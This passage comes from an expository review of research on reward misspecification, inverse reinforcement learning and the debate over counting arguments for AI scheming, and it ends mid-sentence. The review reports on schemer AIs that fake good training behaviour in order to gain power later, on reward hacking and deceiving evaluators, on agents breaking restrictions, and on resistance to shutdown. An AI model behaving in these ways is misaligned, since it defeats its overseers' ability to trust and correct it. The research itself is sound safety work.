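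The theorem requires that rewards can depend on an action's result as well as the action itself. If designers assumed that the driver's reward depended only on choosing the road, the example would no longer work. But they would also be assuming that the driver does not care about snow, which is unlikely.

A change in the discount factor causes a similar problem. If a new courier service has a γ of 0.5, the workshop route is worth only 5 under the first reward, so direct delivery is better, while the second reward still makes the workshop route worth 9. Even a small change can matter. If Φ for the workshop is −100, the reward is −90 for reaching the workshop and 110 for delivering from it. With γ = 0.9 the route is again worth 9, but with γ = 0.89 it is worth 7.9, and the courier switches to direct delivery. Under the first reward, the workshop route would be worth 8.9 and remain the best.

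*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that two reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well in one environment but rank all policies in opposite orders in another. For the standard models of behaviour, such a pair exists whenever the discount factor or the results of actions differ between the two environments. The only exception is a change in the discount factor where actions make no difference to what happens next.

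These are worst cases. Few people would explain a courier's route by a penalty of 90 followed by a prize of 110, and a method that preferred small rewards would not choose that explanation. Observing behaviour in several environments also helps. For example, observing the courier at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 shows which of the two rewards in the table is right. Without such evidence, choosing between the candidates requires some other criterion, so *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats the choice of a policy for a new setting as a problem that needs its own decision rule.

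### Wrong models of the person

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the person's reward leads to behaviour. In practice, the observer's model of behaviour will be wrong to some degree. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out which errors are harmless.

Using the wrong value of β in the Boltzmann model only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If designers need only the best policy, the person can deviate from the model in any way, as long as they take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A model that assumes perfect choices is not robust to any error, because under that assumption every slip counts as a preference.

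None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, though in 2023 they had expected that it would. However small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between them. This matters for inferring people's preferences because published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

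The same paper shows that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can also produce a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 values one option at 0.01 and another at 0. This person chooses the first option 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75 per cent of the time. An observer would need about 108,000 choices to have a 95 per cent chance of correctly inferring which option the person prefers. If the person cares so little, a wrong inference does little harm. But people also choose almost at random when options are hard to understand, and the stakes may then be high. The distance used in the proof ignores the scale of rewards, so it does not distinguish the two cases.

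Experimental results are less discouraging than the theorems. Skalse and Abate cite work by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. Improving models of human behaviour is therefore worthwhile, even without a guarantee.

### Goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* why an observer cannot learn the model of behaviour and the reward together without further assumptions.

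For example, when the judges approved of a robot hand placed between the camera and an object, their ratings fit two explanations. The judges may have wanted the robot to grasp the object and misjudged the depth, or they may have wanted a picture that looked like a grasp and made no mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer who knows the policy π perfectly is looking for a pair with p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. Three pairs are especially simple:

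- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does in each situation, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This person never makes a mistake.
- The person gets −1 for doing whatever π does, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. This person always does the worst possible thing.

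Every pair of planner and reward also has a mirror image, in which the person has the opposite reward and a planner that reverses it before acting. Observing the person in more environments cannot distinguish the two, because both predict the same behaviour in all of them. With no assumptions about the planner, a system cannot guarantee that its regret will be less than half of the maximum possible.

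When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. No correct pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the person's behaviour, because adding the brief instruction "apply the planner to the reward" turns the pair into a program for that behaviour. Each of the three pairs above needs only the program for the behaviour and a few more lines, so all three are among the simplest pairs. A mirror image is also about as simple as the original pair.

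Armstrong and Mindermann also think that a reasonable pair, one that people would accept as a fair account of someone's goals and mistakes, is much more complex because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment on the anchoring bias, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If these details took 1,000 extra bits, a rule that halves an explanation's probability for each bit would make a simple pair 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as a reasonable one.

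They do not prove this part, and it could be wrong. The shortest program for someone's behaviour might work by representing the person's goals and pursuing them imperfectly, and the reasonable pair would then be about as short as the others. Even then, simplicity would give little reason to prefer it, because any remaining difference of a few bits could depend on the programming language.

Asking people which of their actions were mistakes provides more evidence, but their answers also need interpreting. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and others in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

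Yet people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The researchers who added depth cues to the robot-hand experiment made such an assumption when they took the judges to want a real grasp. The Boltzmann model is another example. It treats better actions as more likely, which excludes the mirror image, but it leaves out systematic biases. Inverse reward design, which treats a reward written by designers as evidence about the true one, also needs an assumption about how designers make mistakes.

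### What a larger class costs

Designers may need a lot of evidence to identify the objective, even when that is possible in principle. A standard result in statistical learning theory shows how the amount needed grows with the class of candidate objectives.

Suppose an objective sorts outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable. Designers have a finite class H that contains the true objective, and they see m outcomes, drawn at random and labelled correctly. A candidate that is wrong about more than a share ε of outcomes agrees with all m labels with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than exp(−εm). There are |H| candidates, so the probability that any such candidate survives is at most |H| exp(−εm). This is no more than δ if

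m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The table uses ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, so there is at least a 95 per cent probability that every surviving candidate is correct on at least 99 per cent of outcomes. Each outcome has 20 yes-or-no features, as in the previous section.

| Class of candidate objectives | Bits to specify one | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| A weight of 8 bits for each feature | 160 | 11,400 |
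| The same, with a weight of 8 bits for each pair of features | 1,680 | 117,000 |
| Every way of sorting the outcomes | 1,048,576 | 73 million |

These numbers of examples are sufficient but not necessary. With 20 features there are only about a million outcomes, so designers who can choose their examples could ask about each outcome once and know the answer exactly. If they had to draw outcomes at random, with each equally likely, about 4.1 million examples would typically be enough for the largest class, because they would then have seen 98 per cent of outcomes and could guess half of the rest correctly. The gap between the classes remains very large, because without any assumed structure a label for one outcome provides no information about another.

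An error rate of 1 per cent may also be too high, since regret can be high even when average error is low. For an error rate of one in a million, the same formula gives about 114 million examples, even for the smallest class.

A small class of possible objectives takes little data to narrow down but may exclude the true one. In the earlier example of two drugs that are dangerous together, designers would have to include weights for pairs, which takes roughly ten times as much data, and they may not notice that they need to. If one patient in 10,000 takes both drugs, a sample of 11,400 contains no such patient about a third of the time, and an objective without pair weights will then seem to fit perfectly. If one such patient does appear, designers may mistake the misfit for an error in the label.

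The same trade-off applies to inferring rewards from behaviour. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting rewards to a smaller class might avoid their negative results by excluding the pairs of rewards that cause them, but add that it is hard to ensure that the class contains the true reward. One of their earlier examples shows how much a restriction can exclude. If designers assume that only a single move in the environment earns a reward, a wrong discount factor no longer matters, but only because nobody with such a reward has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. A less rigid option is to prefer a class of likely rewards, such as those with few non-zero values, and to go outside it only if nothing in it fits the behaviour. A guarantee that holds within the class then holds with at least the probability that the true reward belongs to it.

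### Agreement on many objectives

Narrowing down one objective is not enough if people care about several things and more than one person has to agree. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the model of communication from the previous section to M objectives and N parties, who may be people or AI systems. Each objective again has D possible states, and the parties take turns announcing the value they expect. They now have to agree to within ε on every objective, with a total failure probability of at most δ.

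Perfectly rational parties can always reach agreement with a number of messages roughly proportional to

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term counts the messages needed to make the parties' beliefs compatible. As long as two parties disagree, every round of about N messages lets at least one party tell apart states it could not distinguish before. This can happen at most about D times for each of the N parties, so this stage takes at most about N²D messages per objective. The second term counts the further messages needed to reach agreement.

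Nayebi also proves that for some objectives and initial beliefs, no method can succeed with fewer bits than a number proportional to

MN² log(1/ε).

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. The formula supports this only if there are enormously many separate objectives. Ignoring the constant factor, 100 objectives, ten parties and an ε of 0.01 require about 66,000 bits, or eight kilobytes. With the same ε, a million objectives and two parties require about three megabytes. The requirement becomes impossible to meet if there are about as many objectives as states in a large environment. For example, 100 yes-or-no features could mean 2¹⁰⁰ objectives. As with Marklund and colleagues' theorem, the conclusion depends on how much structure people's values have.

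A stronger lower bound applies to parties who first establish shared beliefs by a particular method and whose views shift only gradually with each message. They need a number of bits proportional to

MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)),

where ν measures how far apart their initial beliefs are. For one objective, two parties, 20 features and ν = 0.5, this is about 2.1 million bits. As ν approaches zero, it falls to about 27.

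Real parties cannot calculate their expectations exactly and have to estimate them from samples. For two parties with shared beliefs, one objective, and ε and δ of one half, the bound on the number of steps in Nayebi's procedure has more than ten trillion digits. This is an upper limit for one procedure, so it does not show that agreement is that hard. A lower limit for methods of this kind is more informative. If two parties disagree only about an event with a probability of one in a million, they need on the order of a million samples before their conversation starts. This result shows that random sampling misses rare disagreements. Nayebi infers that reward hacking is inevitable in large environments, but whether a system exploits these disagreements depends on how it is trained. People who suspect a particular danger can also ask about it directly, and Nayebi recommends concentrating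 on the situations that matter most for safety.

The model leaves out the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise. It assumes that all parties score a given state in the same way, disagree only about which state they are in, and report their expectations honestly. It therefore does not cover a judge who mistakes what looks like a grasp in an image for a real one. Nayebi regards the model as a best case and expects agreement to be harder in practice.

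Agreement is easier if the parties share background beliefs, if the task is structured so that they need to consider fewer states, or if they settle for a few objectives. They can also agree only on which action is best, without agreeing on how good each action is. Nayebi proposes looking for a small set of values that would be enough for safety, and has suggested one for *corrigibility*, which is roughly a system's acceptance of correction and shutdown. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a plain-language summary of both pieces of work, presents corrigibility as a target designers could pursue without first specifying everything people value.

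## The dispute over whether the number of possible objectives matters

Some researchers argue that because there are so many possible objectives, an advanced AI system will probably end up with a harmful one unless developers find a reliable way to prevent it. The argument has four premises:

- Human values are complex, so no short list of rules captures them.
- A system can be very capable whatever its final goal is, so greater intelligence will not correct a bad goal.
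- Most possible objectives differ from human values, and training will not reliably pick out one that matches them.
- A capable system that strongly optimises a different objective will bring about a very bad outcome.

Most of the dispute concerns what training picks out, but critics also question how bad the outcome would be.

### Complexity and fragility

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the case for complexity in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagines someone in a wheelchair whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The person has an Outcome Pump, a device that makes a chosen outcome happen. If the wish is for the mother to be farther from the centre of the building, the device might grant it by throwing her out. If the wish is for her to survive, she could still be terribly burned. Yudkowsky accepts that a finite message could describe all the judgements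 a person would make, but expects it to be long.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky adds that leaving out one part of human values could make the future worthless. A system that shared all our values except the dislike of boredom might repeat a single excellent experience forever. Another might value the feeling of helping a friend, but not whether anyone had really helped. *Complexity of value*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, compares this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend.

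A slightly wrong objective sometimes still leads to a nearly right outcome, unlike a phone number with one wrong digit. Yudkowsky's examples omit something completely, as do the proxies in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. If an objective includes everything that matters but weights it slightly wrong, the loss may be tiny, although Cross and colleagues showed that some wrong trade-offs sacrifice an attribute entirely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. That system is misaligned, but nobody would expect it to cause a disaster. Thorstad argues that a system would cause a disaster only if it cared far too little about people losing power over their future, or valued something else so highly that it outweighed this loss.

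Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) argues that a single flaw, easily introduced by accident, could make the future far worse than it might have been, even in a world of abundance with no obvious catastrophe. This supports the claim that the future's value is fragile when measured against the best possible future, but an argument that a system would be catastrophic has to compare the future with that system to the future without it.

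### Intelligence does not determine goals

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* combines this thesis with the complexity of human values and concludes that a random artificial general intelligence is highly unlikely to maximise those values. This conclusion depends on the system being random. Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations are possible, so someone can accept it and still expect training to produce good goals most of the time.

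A longer article, also titled *Complexity of value*, gives a reason to expect otherwise. A system that learns to find correct answers to many different problems should also find them for new problems, because the same methods of reasoning apply. Humans, for example, came to understand general relativity, although their hunter-gatherer ancestors faced no problem like it. The article argues that values have no common core comparable to these methods, so a system that learned to behave well in three kinds of situation may behave badly in a fourth. On this view, a system's abilities would carry over to new situations more reliably than its good behaviour.

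### Counting the goals that training would reward

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, applies a counting argument to an especially dangerous kind of system, the *schemer*, which performs well in training in order to gain power later. Suppose training rewards a system for collecting gold coins within an episode (one round of training). A non-schemer that performs well must want something very close to gold coins in that episode, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because performing well now might help it pursue any of these later. The argument is that more possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore perform well, so training will probably produce a schemer.

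Carlsmith calls this the *strict* counting argument and doubts it, because it treats training as a random choice among all systems that earn a high reward. People can build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars, because they don't arrange the parts at random. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of training can halve the number of candidates, 100 steps are enough to offset this ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

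But a training step can separate two goals only if they lead to different behaviour or use different amounts of the system's resources. If schemers and non-schemers behave identically in training, more rewards of the same kind cannot distinguish them, just as the courier's deliveries could not distinguish two reward functions. Training would have to favour non-schemers for some other reason. Carlsmith suggests that schemers might perform slightly worse, because they must also work out how good behaviour serves their goal and look for chances to escape.

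Carlsmith gives more weight to a *hazy* counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight as a possibility unless there is a strong reason to think training prevents it. Carlsmith calls this argument unprincipled and informal. By analogy, if a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is some reason to guess that Bob ate at a Chinese restaurant, but it matters little if Bob much prefers Mexican food. Taking other considerations into account, Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed system that is somewhat more capable than people, understands its own situation and was trained with the standard methods of the time.

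### The same count applied to ordinary learning

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would predict that training nearly always produces neural networks that memorise their training data rather than generalise. A network that generalises must answer new questions correctly, while one that memorises can answer them in any way, so there are far more ways to memorise than to generalise.

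One example in the dispute is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has more than 430 million digits. The network trained on only 992 pairs. Such networks learn to add even though very few of the assignments that get those 992 pairs right also get more than half of the other pairs right. The share that does is too small for standard software to calculate.

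A great many networks can fit the training data but do badly on new data, yet normal training does not settle on one. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Many had parameters close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5 per cent of new cases right. Larger networks can represent even more bad solutions, but they usually generalise better.

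This is strong evidence against treating training as a random draw from all functions that fit the data. It does not show which goal a capable system will acquire, because a system's abilities can generalise very well even if it uses them for the wrong purpose.

### Counts weighted by simplicity

Belrose and Pope count functions, but training adjusts a network's parameters, and many more parameter settings produce a simple function than a complicated one. Several commenters on their essay argue that the count should therefore give simpler functions more weight, and a count weighted this way predicts that networks generalise.

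The addition example shows why. Suppose a program for adding takes 1,000 bits and each extra bit halves a program's weight. A rival program looks up its answers in a randomly filled table. The instruction to use a table can be very short, but the table has only about a one in 2¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ chance of containing all 992 training answers. After training, the adding program is therefore more than 2¹³⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the random table.

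Steven Byrnes argues in a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that a system with almost any goal would deliberately give the right answers in training if it understood that doing so would help it later. So training examples that rule out tables of random answers would not rule out random goals. Byrnes accepts that counting provides negligible evidence of doom if there is some other reason to exclude this kind of scheming.

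The number of possible goals can still matter when simpler goals are weighted as more likely. Suppose the intended goal takes 20 bits to describe, and 1,000 other goals that do equally well in training take 25 bits each. Each of the others is 1/32 as likely as the intended goal, but together they are about 31 times as likely. If they took 35 bits each, they would together be about 3 per cent as likely. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that enough unintended goals are nearly as simple as the intended one, and nobody has measured this for a real network.

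The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that an AI would aim for something other than what it was trained for "because there are many ways to perform well in training." Another commenter responds with the example of the agent that ran to the end of a game level instead of towards the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed this, although a vast number of strange policies would still have fitted the data. This supports Belrose and Pope for simple systems, but it does not test the case that worries Byrnes, because an agent that plays a small video game cannot plan to deceive its trainers.

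### When a system starts to understand its training

The order in which a system learns things may therefore matter more than the number of possible objectives. Carlsmith argues that before a system understands it is in training, training penalises any goal that makes it sacrifice reward, which should move its goal towards the intended one. Once it understands, a small change to its goal might make it a schemer. For example, it could come to want gold coins over all time instead of only in the current episode. Carlsmith thinks the nearest goal that earns full reward could then be a scheming one, but doubts that training would find it if the intermediate steps brought no gain.

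*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, also treats this as an open question. Several goals can fit the rewards in training, and which of them the system carries into new situations depends on its *inductive biases*, the tendencies that make training favour one solution over another when both fit the data. Deceptive behaviour of this kind has several causes, including undesirable long-term goals, and the paper expresses the least certainty about whether training will produce such goals.

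Belrose and Pope find the evidence about inductive biases reassuring. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The bias towards smooth functions is relevant evidence, but networks also learn tasks in which a single word reverses the right answer, so the bias cannot be absolute.

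They also doubt that a system searching for a high score will pursue it in every way it can. In one of their examples, a hospital's planning system generates many plans for operations and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With more plans to choose from, the system would not start blackmailing the hospital's managers, because the classifier was trained on ordinary medical records and nothing in them would lead it to give such a plan an extreme score. The system would more likely find a plan that confuses the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. That plan would still fail the patients, so the example is a reason to doubt that the system would seek power, but not that it would hack its reward.

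### No neutral way to count

Counting arguments rely on the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. Their results depend on how you divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a blog post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If you draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and then a random straight line between two points on the circle, the probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you choose the line. The probability is one third if you choose the line's two ends at random, one half if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and one quarter if you choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

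Thorstad finds a similar problem in a theorem by Turner and colleagues (2021), which people often cite as evidence that AI systems will resist shutdown. The theorem implies that if you shuffle a set of rewards among the possible states of the world, actions that keep more options open tend to be best in more of the resulting arrangements. For example, suppose a system can shut down or continue, and continuing lets it choose between two other final states. If the three final states have different rewards, shutting down is best in only a third of the arrangements.

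Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states that the system can never leave, such as counting different numbers of sheep. If there are 98 of these and still two other final states, entering Dreamland is best in 98 per cent of arrangements. A sensible system would care little how many sheep it counts, so the larger count of states should not change what we expect it to do. But then the original count was not a good guide to its behaviour either.

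Thorstad adds that a well-trained system could not easily have had most rearrangements of its values. A person who helps an old lady across the road could instead have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, but the number of terrible options does not make the person's preference for helping a matter of luck. This objection is only as strong as the comparison between training and a decent upbringing. Thorstad supports that comparison by pointing to the ability of advanced systems to learn about morality.

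A commenter on the 2026 post replies that friendly goals are a tiny fraction of almost any space of goals, however one describes it, unless the description includes very specific information. The post's author answers with an example from biology. Very few of the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. The author accepts that counting possible goals provides some evidence, but thinks a count should carry less weight the less it resembles how developers actually train systems. Training on human text and feedback supplies a lot of specific information about what people want, and the count matters less if that information also shapes what the system pursues.

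### What language models know about values

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claims that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, showed part of the problem to be easier than researchers at MIRI had suggested. Barnett distinguishes two tasks: specifying a function that judges how good outcomes are about as well as an ordinary person does, and making an AI system pursue what the function recommends. GPT-4 usually gave sensible answers to moral questions, and Barnett expected developers would soon be able to use a similar model as the function. The argument depends on the model stating its judgements openly, since a system that understood values but lied about them would not provide a usable function.

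Thorstad makes a related argument about mis-specified rewards. In an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligent system has the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible, so it gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the same goal and asked whether it would consider this plan. It refused because the plan would cause unnecessary harm, so it clearly understood that the goal had unstated limits. But answering a hypothetical question is a weak test of behaviour, and agents in AM-Bench usually broke restrictions that their instructions left out.

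### Knowing values and pursuing them

The usual reply to Barnett is that knowing what people value is different from pursuing it. Barnett reports that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger say they always expected an advanced AI to understand human values, and that the hard part is making it care about them. Soares has written that most of the problem is "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all". On this view, complexity matters because all the details of human values have to be in the system's preferences, not just in its knowledge of the world.

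A 2017 MIRI research agenda, which Barnett quotes, illustrates the difference with contraception. People know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but knowing this does not make them object to contraceptives. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical response to Yudkowsky and Soares, objects that their case for alien preferences rests on an analogy with evolution instead of testable evidence. The analogy shows that a capable mind can understand the process that shaped it without adopting that process's "goal", but it gives little information about how often this will happen in AI training, where developers can choose the data and correct the behavior they see.

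Barnett agrees that it is not enough for an AI to understand human values, and does not claim that GPT-4 cares about them. But Barnett thinks MIRI researchers used to present both understanding and caring as difficult to achieve. In a 2017 talk, Soares described a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and explained that Mickey's objective had left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett replies that language models usually do what their users mean and rarely follow instructions so literally that the result is disastrous.

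In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, Barnett also considers whether GPT-4 might only be predicting or faking moral behaviour. Barnett finds it more plausible that good behaviour generalises naturally, as many other learned properties do, but accepts that this would not immediately imply the same for systems smarter than people. Byrnes's argument about scheming explains why that step is disputed. GPT-4's good behaviour is evidence about what training produces in a system with limited ability to plan around its training, but a much more capable schemer would behave equally well until it had an opportunity to gain power.

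As Dragan warned, training can also reward the wrong thing in models that already know a lot about values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

Barnett's proposed function would face a similar difficulty. Barnett describes it in one place as a function that a system could safely optimise, and in another as one whose judgements are about as good as an ordinary person's. A function could meet the second standard without meeting the first. The people who rated the robot hand had ordinary judgement, and a system that optimised their ratings learned to deceive them. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, since Yudkowsky's essay about wishes was about capturing the judgements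 a person would make. This is a fair point about the essay, but it does not show that the function would be safe to optimise.

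## Experiments that strengthen the agent and keep the objective fixed

The theories disagree about whether a more capable system does more harm with a flawed objective. Researchers can test this by giving the same flawed objective to agents of different strength and scoring the results against the true objective, which plays no part in training. They must know the true objective to do this, so most of these experiments use simulations or an invented standard of quality.

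### Nine flawed objectives in four simulations

Pan and colleagues published an early systematic study in 2022 using four simulated tasks. In the traffic task, an agent controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the pandemic task, which uses data from Austin, Texas, it chooses each day whether to raise, lower or keep the level of social distancing. In the glucose task, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

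They wrote nine flawed proxies for these tasks and trained neural networks of different sizes on each. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task. As the networks grew, the true reward fell with five of the nine proxies, abruptly in four of those cases.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on smooth acceleration | No fall |
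| Traffic | Too little weight on avoiding lane changes | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near the merge | Abrupt fall |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No fall |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Abrupt fall |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No fall |
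| Glucose | Health risk instead of financial cost | Gradual fall |

In the third traffic case, a self-driving car has to join a busy highway from a side road. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the side road and leave it there. Highway traffic then moved faster, which raised the average speed, but the average commute also got longer because the stopped car never reached its destination.

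Average speed and average journey time can both rise at once, as an invented example shows. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 cars travel at 20 metres per second, and each takes 50 seconds to cover one kilometre. If it waits, the other 19 travel at 25 metres per second, and the average speed of all 20 is 23.75. If it waits for ten minutes and then drives at 25, its journey takes 640 seconds, the others take 40 seconds each, and the average is 70 seconds. A stopped car can reduce average speed only by its own small share, but it adds to the average journey time for as long as it waits.

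The other abrupt falls that Pan and colleagues examined also came with a change in the agent's strategy, so they were hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. A good correlation between proxy and true reward did not prevent a fall either. Across 30 runs of each trained agent, the two were positively correlated in most cases, and of the four environments, only the highway merge had a negative correlation.

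Some of the falls in the true objective can be interpreted differently. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks' extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved. That is a failure for a patient who can barely afford insulin, but a patient who cares mainly about health would prefer the larger network. In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions sooner and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They scored worse because the true objective included a political penalty for acting before the public could see a reason to.

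A more skilled agent can also do better on both the proxy and the intended objective. When the Riverraid proxy rewarded survival and penalised shooting, agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, and they earned a high proxy reward for doing nothing.

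Pan and colleagues varied three other kinds of capability. In Riverraid, they used a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. Longer training on this proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered it. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic task, and more testing for infection lowered it slightly in the pandemic task. The proxy reward in those two tasks stayed about the same or showed no clear trend, so it is unclear whether optimising the proxy harder caused the losses in true reward.

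The experimenters chose the proxies, so the result of five out of nine can't be used to estimate how often real objectives fail. The networks were also tiny by current standards. In the merging task, the network that Pan and colleagues treated as trustworthy had a single hidden layer of four units.

### A reward model in place of people

Objectives learned from human judgements are harder to test, because measuring true quality would take a huge number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its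 scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

They used two methods of optimisation. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both, they measured the distance d from the starting policy as the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in gold score closely followed

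R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

α reflects how much the early optimisation helps, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors erode the gain. Both values differ between the two methods. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In the other formula, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance.

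For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 answers to reach. Halving β doubles the peak gain, but reaching it would take a KL divergence of 25, or about 200 billion answers.

Gao and colleagues devised the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers and then used it to predict results for up to 60,000, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve to known results. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be exact near the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

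Larger proxy reward models gave better results. With reinforcement learning, α hardly changed as the reward model grew, while β fell smoothly, so the language model could be optimized further before its gold score declined. More training data for the proxy also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data made a substantial difference, but training on the same data four times had no effect.

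The size of the policy mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gave better answers from the start and gained less from optimisation. But both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. This is evidence against the simple claim that stronger systems exploit a flawed objective more, though it comes from only two model sizes. Gao and colleagues thought neither model was powerful enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately, and warned that the trends might not hold for models that could.

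The gold model makes the experiment affordable, but it also removes one source of error, because its scores are correct by definition. Human judges can be wrong about what they want or what they see, as in the robot-hand experiment.

### What later experiments changed

Some developers skip the reward model and train a language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also describes these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

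Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain in true reward can be no larger than

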